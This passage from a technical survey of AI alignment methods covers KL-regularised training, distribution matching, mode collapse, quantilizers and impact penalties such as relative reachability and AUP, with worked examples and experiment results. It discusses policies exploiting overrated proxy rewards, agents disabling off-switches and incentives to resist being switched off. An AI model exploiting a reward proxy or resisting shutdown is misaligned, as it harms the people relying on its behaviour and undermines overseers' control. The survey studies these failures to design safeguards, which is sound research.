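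Halving $\beta$ squares every likelihood, which is like counting the same evidence twice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing $\beta$. Nor does it establish that the evidence is reliable. In the preference studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A learned preference score, once exponentiated, need not behave like a real probability. The update is sound only if the designer has reason to give the scores as much weight as the formula does.

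### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak, Perez and Buckley see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating two steps, first defining a target distribution and then finding a way to sample from it. Each step can fail on its own. The target may describe the wrong behaviour, or the policy may not match the target.

A developer might want a chatbot that never curses but otherwise behaves normally. The target distribution assigns zero probability to every response that contains a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The developer could train a model towards this target, or discard any response that contains a curse and draw again. Redrawing matches the target exactly, and requires about 5% more samples if 5% of the base model's responses contain a curse.

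An explicit target distribution can also set requirements for a model's outputs as a whole, which a reward for single responses cannot. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of a model that should mention women in half of its texts. A single text either mentions women or does not, and rewarding the texts that do would push the share towards 100%.

#### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from its target $\pi^*$. *Reverse KL*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, averages over what the policy produces, while *forward KL*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over what the target would produce.

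Suppose the target gives two correct proofs, A and B, a probability of one half each. A policy that always writes A has a reverse KL of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but an infinite forward KL, because it never produces B. A policy that divides its output equally among A, B and a wrong proof has a forward KL of only 0.41 nats but an infinite reverse KL. Minimising reverse KL therefore favours concentrating on some of the good outputs, while minimising forward KL favours covering all of them, at the risk of including bad ones. Both are zero when the policy matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the match is imperfect.

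The KL-penalised objective minimises reverse KL, which is convenient because it needs samples only from the policy. Forward KL calls for samples from the target, which developers usually can't draw. *Distributional policy gradients* (DPG) get round this by sampling from the policy and correcting for the difference. In the version that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues recommend, each sampled response changes the policy in proportion to

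$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1.$$

If the target frequency of a response is 2% and the policy produces it 1% of the time, the weight is $+1$ and training makes the response more common. If the policy produces it 4% of the time, the weight is $-0.5$ and training makes it rarer. An ordinary reward stays the same however often the policy produces the response, but this weight falls to zero once the frequencies match. Subtracting 1 makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. In experiments on controlling the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, models trained with the subtraction met the constraints better and needed fewer samples.

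Korbak, Perez and Buckley use methods of this kind to argue that the standard recipe owes its success to distribution matching. Reward maximisation degenerates without divergence minimisation, but divergence minimisation gives results comparable to the standard recipe even without reward maximisation. This comparison supports their conclusion about collapse, but it is weaker evidence about proxy exploitation, since both methods take the reward model as given.

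In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) extended DPG to all f-divergences, including both directions of KL. They found that no single divergence was best for every purpose. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, often did much better than forward KL and struck a good balance between meeting preferences and keeping variety.

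#### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or *GFlowNets*, build an object, such as a molecule or a sentence, step by step. They are trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. The process is usually pictured as water that enters at a starting point, where nothing has been built yet, and divides at each step. Training adjusts how the water divides until the amount reaching each finished object equals its reward.

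Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted this to language models that reason at length. In the notation used here, their starting point is to minimise

$$\left(\ln Z + \ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_0(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where a small extra network learns $Z$. The expression is zero for every response exactly when $\pi$ equals the KL-regularised optimum $\pi^*$. So a GFlowNet with a base policy built into its reward has the same target as ordinary KL-penalised training, although it gets there by a different route. Their final method also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the response to keep training stable, which changes the target somewhat.

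*Inverse probability scaling* aims at proportional sampling more directly. It divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives that outcome, so common outcomes lose their advantage. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a KL penalty on an ordinary objective only counteracts collapse and needs careful tuning, whereas with this scaling the penalty just sets how close the policy stays to the reference model.

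### What the experiments measured

Most recent tests use tasks where a program checks whether the answer is right. They measure accuracy and variety, but seldom hidden harm.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their target distribution excluded incorrect proofs and kept the base model's relative probabilities for correct ones. They varied a parameter $\alpha$ that shifts the divergence smoothly from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. They trained each model on 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, measuring the share it solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

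The comparison method was GRPO, a standard method that rewards answers for beating the average of a sampled group. It did far better than the base model on the first attempt, but the base model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one problem examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. The setting $\alpha = 0.25$ solved the most problems in 256 attempts and beat the base model at every number of attempts. At $\alpha = 0.999$, which is close to reverse KL, the model roughly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy and generally kept more variety. The target was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the choice of divergence matters in practice, though only for one task and one base model.

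Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with GRPO and with PPO, an older standard method, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Average accuracy | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL lost to both on one of the six, AMC 2023, at both sizes. Another language model judged how much the solutions differed and gave FlowRL nearly double PPO's diversity score. The result also depends on a correction for training on samples from a slightly older version of the policy. Without it, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

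Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL. Their method samples a group of answers, computes how a reward-weighted target would divide probability among them, and penalises the policy for dividing it differently. They tested it on hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. It scored 43.9% for solution quality against GRPO's 40.1%, and 43.1% against 38.4% when the problems were presented as images. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2%. The penalty covers only sampled answers, so it can't protect a good solution that the policy has stopped producing.

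Other researchers keep ordinary reward maximisation and change the direction of the penalty that ties the policy to its reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or none, solved fewer problems over repeated attempts and forgot old skills. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, the reverse-KL models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. A forward-KL penalty preserved several styles of solution. But in the mathematics experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which used a much smaller model, reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random. A theoretical analysis, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), may explain why results vary. It finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity and helps if the base model is already capable,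 but holds back a weak one.

### When the target itself is collapsed

Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on the divergence, and consider the target sound. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Under $\pi^*$, the relative probability of two responses follows from

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

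With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy more than $10^{43}$ times likelier than the other, so a policy that matched this target perfectly would have collapsed.

If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a checked problem, the second term disappears and $\beta$ has no effect. An answer that the base model gives a hundred times as often as another stays a hundred times as likely. Kruszewski and colleagues see this as a virtue because it preserves the base model's knowledge, but GX-Chen and colleagues see it as a defect. They trained a model to output 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. In all but one run of ordinary KL-penalised training, the model settled on a single answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

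Both explanations can be right. The Lean experiments held the target fixed and found that the divergence mattered, while the formula shows that some targets leave little diversity to preserve.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of rare good answers until every answer above a quality threshold has the same target probability. With this change, many runs of the two-number task produced both numbers almost equally often. On open-ended chat requests, a reward model not used in training scored the better version of the method at 1.60 and GRPO at 1.32. The better version's answers also fell into more distinct kinds, but they were no more varied than GRPO's by a measure based on meaning.

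This remedy has a serious drawback as a safety measure, because it removes the base policy's influence on everything above the threshold. A response that the base policy would give once in a billion times becomes as likely as the most common good one, provided the proxy scores it highly enough. Exploits are often both rare under the base policy and scored highly by the proxy.

Switching from a reverse-KL to a forward-KL penalty can also weaken the protection. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then becomes $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, with $\beta = 1$, the exploit that scores 2 gets a probability of 31%, compared with less than half a percent under the usual reverse-KL penalty. A forward-KL penalty is large when the policy abandons what the base policy does, but it grows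 little when one rare action becomes common.

### A perfect match to a dangerous target

With the same 1,000 plans, exact matching to $\pi^*$ keeps the exploit rare only if its score isn't too high. At $\beta = 1$, each plan's weight is $e$ raised to the power of its score. The 999 harmless plans, with scores from 0 to 1, have a combined weight of about 1,717. An exploit that scores 2 has a weight of 7.4, so the policy chooses it 0.43% of the time, for an expected hidden cost of about 43. If the exploit scores 10, its weight is about 22,000, so the policy chooses it 92.8% of the time and the expected hidden cost is about 9,280.

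| Rule | Chance of the exploit if it scores 2 | Chance if it scores 10 | Expected hidden cost if it scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 1$ | 0.43% | 92.8% | 9,280 |
| Match $\pi^*$ with scores clipped at 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 16 |
| Sample in proportion to the score | 0.40% | 2.0% | 196 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 1% | 100 |

With the lower-scoring exploit, the matched policy is safer than the 10% quantilizer, but its average proxy score is only 0.59, compared with the quantilizer's 0.96. With the higher-scoring exploit, the matched policy is almost as harmful as a maximiser. It makes that exploit 928 times more likely, whereas the quantilizer can make a plan at most ten times more likely. If there were more plans to choose from, a high enough score could raise the matched policy's factor without limit. A reward model with heavy-tailed errors would occasionally produce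 such scores.

A smaller $\beta$ has a similar effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the exploit that scores 2 gets 99.5% of the probability. In all of these cases, training has worked and the policy matches the target exactly, so how well matching protects people depends on how well the designer chose the target.

### What a better target can contain

Defenders can reply that nobody has to choose this target. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) argues for keeping a human prior because designers will never be certain that they have the right reward. Human-written text contains a great deal of information about what people want, including things nobody thought to put in a reward. A model that stays close to the human prior may act and reason in ways that people can follow, and may avoid actions no person would consider.

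The simplest improvement is to reduce the influence of extreme scores. If scores can only run from 0 to $R$, no response becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times likelier than under the base policy. Clipping the scores at 1, with $\beta = 1$, gives a cap of about 2.7, which is stricter than the 10% quantilizer's cap of 10. However, the cap depends on both $R$ and $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 would raise it to $e^{1000}$. Sampling in proportion to the score itself, without the exponential, also helps. In the example, the exploit would then have to score about 500 to have an even chance of being sampled.

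A target can also include hard constraints, like the ban on cursing, although a filter removes only what it detects. Softer evidence can still help. Korbak describes alignment as a series of layers, each of which updates the previous layer's result on new evidence about human preferences. Suppose an independent monitor gives the exploit that scores 10 a 1% chance of being acceptable and passes every harmless plan. Multiplying the exploit's weight by 0.01 reduces its share from 92.8% to about 11%. This is a large improvement but still a poor result, because the second layer has to correct for the first one's overconfidence.

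Korbak also suggests accounting for disagreement about values by averaging over several points of view. The result depends heavily on how the designer does this. Suppose two reward models give the harmless plans the same scores, but one scores the exploit 10 and the other scores it 0. Mixing the two resulting targets half and half gives the exploit a probability of 46%. Averaging the two scores first gives 8%. Using the lower score for each plan gives 0.06%, but also rejects good plans that only one model scores highly.

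Developers can always inspect an explicit target before training starts. In the usual method, the target is implicit in a reward model and a coefficient that developers tune by trial and error. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that stating the target openly makes designers more accountable, but they concede that their more diverse models follow the checker less strictly. That would be more worrying in a model meant to obey a safety policy than in one that writes proofs.

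A designer can inspect the target concretely, because the ratio formula compares any two responses without computing $Z$. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the exploit reaches even odds at a score of about 7.4. Unless the designer knows that the reward model never overrates a plan by that much, they should clip the scores or raise $\beta$, and accept a policy that behaves more like the base.

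## The case for penalising an agent's impact

Unlike quantilization and distribution matching, an impact penalty does not need some trusted behaviour for the agent to stay close to. The agent may do things that no person has ever done, provided they leave the rest of the world largely unchanged.

The case for penalising an agent's impact starts from the difficulty of listing everything the agent must not do. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of a powerful AI whose goal is to filter spam. Shutting down the internet would achieve that goal. The designers can add a rule against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein propose requiring the AI to change very little instead of writing such a list. It would then filter a few more messages and leave the internet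 running, even if the designers had forgotten to forbid shutting it down.

Penalising impact helps only if impact is easier to specify than value. Naiff and Goel (2023) give several reasons to think it is in *Low-impact agency*. People who disagree about what is good can still agree about what is a big change. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about impact, a cautious designer can count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is, because overestimating impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. The measure can also include things that few people value for their own sake, such as the moon, because its disappearance would be a reliable sign that something had gone badly wrong.

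Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add in *Conservative Agency* that designers rarely get a reward right the first time, so they watch the agent, fix the reward and try again. They can fix a reward that sends a factory robot to the wrong place, but if the robot breaks an expensive machine, a better reward won't undo the damage. On this view, the penalty doesn't have to make the reward right, as long as it keeps mistakes repairable until the designers have improved the reward.

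### What counts as a large change

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's goal as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no success at the task can pay for unlimited impact.

The baseline is a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. This could happen if the start signal had to pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI could then compare how likely various futures are if the signal gets through and if it is blocked.

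Physically, every action changes everything, because particles end up in different places and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". If $V$ is the full list of values, one measure of impact is

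$$R = \max_v \left|\,P(V = v \mid \text{on}) - P(V = v \mid \text{off})\,\right|.$$

An AI that took over the world's resources would disturb many of these variables, and each extra variable makes it harder to gain great power unnoticed. The formula compares probabilities because the world is chaotic. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this swings a close election. Nobody could have predicted the effect, so the probabilities hardly change and the penalty is small.

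Someone still has to choose which variables to use in measuring impact. Naiff and Goel recount the case of an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, so that the planets' orbits shift over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. A measure of impact therefore needs some information about what people care about, though perhaps much less than a complete account of their values.

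A low-impact AI might also do nothing useful. A strictly low-impact AI would not deflect an asteroid, since saving the Earth is a very large change. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, each of which computes one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser. Each AI considers its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds one coordinate is useless, so providing it changes nothing. When both AIs are on, the laser has both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can detect each other.

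### A price on deviation

Later researchers turned the idea into something that a reinforcement learner can compute. At each step the agent receives the proxy reward minus a charge for impact:

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action leads to, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the impact penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the choice of baseline from the choice of $d$ and showed that each causes its own problems.

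Impact penalties discourage irreversible changes instead of forbidding them, because some tasks require such changes. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, for example. The penalty should be large enough that the agent walks round a vase instead of knocking it over, but small enough that it still breaks the eggs.

### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as the agent found it. This works if nothing else changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square elsewhere in the room. But a customer eating the sushi is an irreversible departure from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which the researchers call *interference*.

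An inaction baseline that runs from the start of the task avoids interference. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the baseline doesn't penalise the agent for letting it happen. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

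Turner and colleagues' *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there is the default and incurs no penalty. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent is never penalised. The usual remedy is to simulate what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase when it lets go.

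Even with the simulation, the penalty fails to prevent some delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation assumes it will do nothing afterwards. It receives this penalty even if it then closes the door. One step later, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does give it a reason, since the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

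Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want this kind. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. The 2020 paper suggests using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it earns more by leaving the rescued vase intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Many tasks also have no clear finished state. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

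Researchers disagree about whether the baseline itself should be safe. For Krakovna and colleagues, it only separates what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in the literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that does no harm. If a car's driver does nothing, for example, the car soon crashes. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent driving the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but each task would then need its own default.

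### How far from the baseline?

A natural way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent could still get back. Let $N_\pi(x; y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The *reachability* of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;\,y)}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma = 1$ and moves have certain outcomes, $R$ is 1 when the agent can get to $y$ at all and 0 when it can't. The *unreachability* measure is $1 - R(s; s')$, the difficulty of getting from the present state to the baseline state.

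The trouble is that every irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* considers all the states $x$ in the set of possible states $S$, and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer picks $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent pays for changing these amounts, compared with doing nothing (written $\varnothing$):

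$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The 2019 version divides the sum of the changes by the sum of the $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ instead of by $n$, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

In a standard test, a box sits between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there, but ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state exactly.

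Suppose a small version of this room has ten states, all of which the agent can reach at the start. It can reach nine after pushing the box right, and only two after pushing it into the corner. For AUP, let each auxiliary reward function give every state a random number between 0 and 1, and let $Q_i$ be the highest number the agent can still reach. The highest of $k$ such numbers averages $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.909 for ten states, 0.900 for nine and 0.667 for two.

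| Move | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | AUP, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box right | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Push the box into the corner | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.242 |

If the longer route earns the agent 2 fewer points of reward, an unreachability penalty never makes that route worthwhile, because the penalty is the same for both pushes. With relative reachability, the agent takes the longer route once $\lambda$ exceeds 2 divided by 0.7, or about 2.9. With AUP, the threshold is about 8.6.

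The example also suggests why random goals can protect something that nobody mentioned. A random reward function loses value from the corner push unless its best state is one of the two that remain, so the chance that it loses nothing is only 20%. The chance that none of five such functions loses value is about 0.03%. Turner and colleagues argue that the real world is similar. Breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. The true objective is probably among the many goals affected, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

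AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. The drawback, according to Krakovna and colleagues, is that penalising every change also makes it harder for the agent to bring about good ones.

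Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure in 2020 from a different argument. They argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore give the agent a bonus for being able to complete possible *future tasks*, each of which is to reach some state. On its own, this bonus would lead the agent to take the customer's sushi, in case a future task needs it. To prevent that, they imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy up to now, and they give the bonus for a task only when both agents would have finished it. If our agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the bonus is $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$. This can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, which is what the agent would get by following the baseline policy, so the bonus gives it no reason to interfere. The proof covers only worlds without chance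 events, where the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Results in small gridworlds

Researchers first tested these ideas between 2018 and 2020, in grids of a few dozen squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents with every combination of the three baselines and the main deviation measures. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions put the rescued vase back on the belt. Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests.

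For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score on the true objective. A real designer can't do that, because the true objective is what the proxy fails to capture. The experiments therefore show that a good setting exists in these grids, but not that a designer would find it.

Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids, each with a different side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agents had 30 random auxiliary reward functions and a $\lambda$ of 0.67. The full AUP agent used the stepwise baseline and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

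| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
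| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table is stronger evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better. A model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch test because it couldn't simulate later steps and so accounted for only the immediate effect of each action. AUP could avoid side effects with as few as five random reward functions.

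The 2020 paper on future tasks added a harder puzzle, in which the agent collects coins from behind boxes that can get stuck against walls.

| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner | Boxes stuck, two-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

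With three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it left about one side effect per attempt on average, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

### A larger test in SafeLife

Memory is a general problem for relative reachability because it compares every state with every other. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much larger testing ground and said that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

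SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can grow large and chaotic. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. This proxy reward ignores the existing green patterns, but a hidden score measures how badly the agent disturbs them.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made AUP work there with a single auxiliary reward. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. They used its observations to train a network that compresses each view of the grid into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. They gave it no information about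 green cells. The table compares this agent with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

This is the best evidence that a penalty can protect things its designer never named, with little loss of task performance. But the protection was far from complete, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. A much cruder penalty, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting value, led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks, though its agents received less reward. When new cells appeared at random, those agents wandered and usually received no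 reward.

Using more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the small grids, but in SafeLife one auxiliary reward worked well and four or eight did worse. Turner and colleagues could only guess at the reason.

### Setting the price

In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the best harmless plan scores 1 and the exploit scores 2. Suppose the exploit has a measured impact of 5 and every other plan has an impact of 0. The agent rejects the exploit if $2 - 5\lambda$ is less than 1, so with any $\lambda$ above 0.2 it chooses the best harmless plan every time. When the measure works, a penalty can therefore remove the incentive to take the exploit, whereas a quantilizer would still take it occasionally.

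Real plans usually have some impact. Suppose every useful plan has an impact of 1, while doing nothing has a score of 0 and an impact of 0. If the best useful plan scores 1, it is worth $1 - \lambda$ after the penalty, so $\lambda$ must be below 1 for the agent to prefer that plan to doing nothing.

| Exploit's score | Exploit's measured impact | Impact of useful plans | Values of $\lambda$ that give useful, harmless behaviour |
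|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | above 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | between 0.25 and 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the third row, the agent does nothing if $\lambda$ is above 2 and takes the exploit if it is below 2. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the agent's first action may be dangerous if a designer chooses $\lambda$ in the obvious way, by starting very high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Even if a safe range exists, it may be so narrow that the designer skips it. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on the task score helps, because it prevents an exploit from outweighing the penalty with an enormous score.

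Tuning the penalty weight $\lambda$ was safer in the gridworlds. In the crate test, Turner and colleagues found that a designer could apparently lower $\lambda$ until the agent became effective, without the agent behaving harmfully along the way. When $\lambda$ was too high, the agent didn't finish at all. This was partly because reaching the goal ended the game and wiped out every auxiliary reward, so with their scaling the agent earned $1 - \lambda$ for success, which is negative for any $\lambda$ above 1.

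Choosing how heavily to penalise impact is harder in a chaotic environment. Lindner and colleagues point out that if ordinary movements alter the weather, for example, every action looks impactful. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from moving, while a light one may fail to deter real harm. Better prediction can make this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the consequences of its actions.

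### Adjusting the price after each loss

Recent work has applied these ideas to language models that use tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects during evaluation, for example by having another model imitate the tools so that risky actions have no consequences. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead applies a penalty while the agent is working and sets the size of the penalty based on experience.

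They keep the form of AUP but replace its value functions, which are hard to compute outside simple simulations, with arbitrary scorers. A scorer $q_i$ can be a smaller language model that rates each possible action for honesty, say. At each step, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|,$$

where $U$ is the agent's own score for the action and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. The system then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the price:

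$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The designer chooses the target loss rate $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full loss raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so $\lambda$ has no net change when one step in ten is a full loss and the rest are harmless.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After $t+1$ steps, starting from $\lambda_0$, the total loss exceeds $\alpha(t+1)$ by exactly $(\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/\eta$. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a price so high that the agent always chooses the baseline action. If that action never causes a loss, $\lambda$ can't rise more than one step beyond $\bar\lambda$. The average loss is therefore at most

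$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It requires a baseline action that is always safe, scorers that rate every other action at least slightly differently from it, and a loss that the system can observe after each step.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Hero of Kendrickstone* for 100 steps, ten times per setting. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

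| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. At the loosest target, the agent had about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. The theorem gives only a loose bound over a run of 100 steps. If $\bar\lambda$ were 1, for example, it would allow an average loss of up to 16% at the 5% target.

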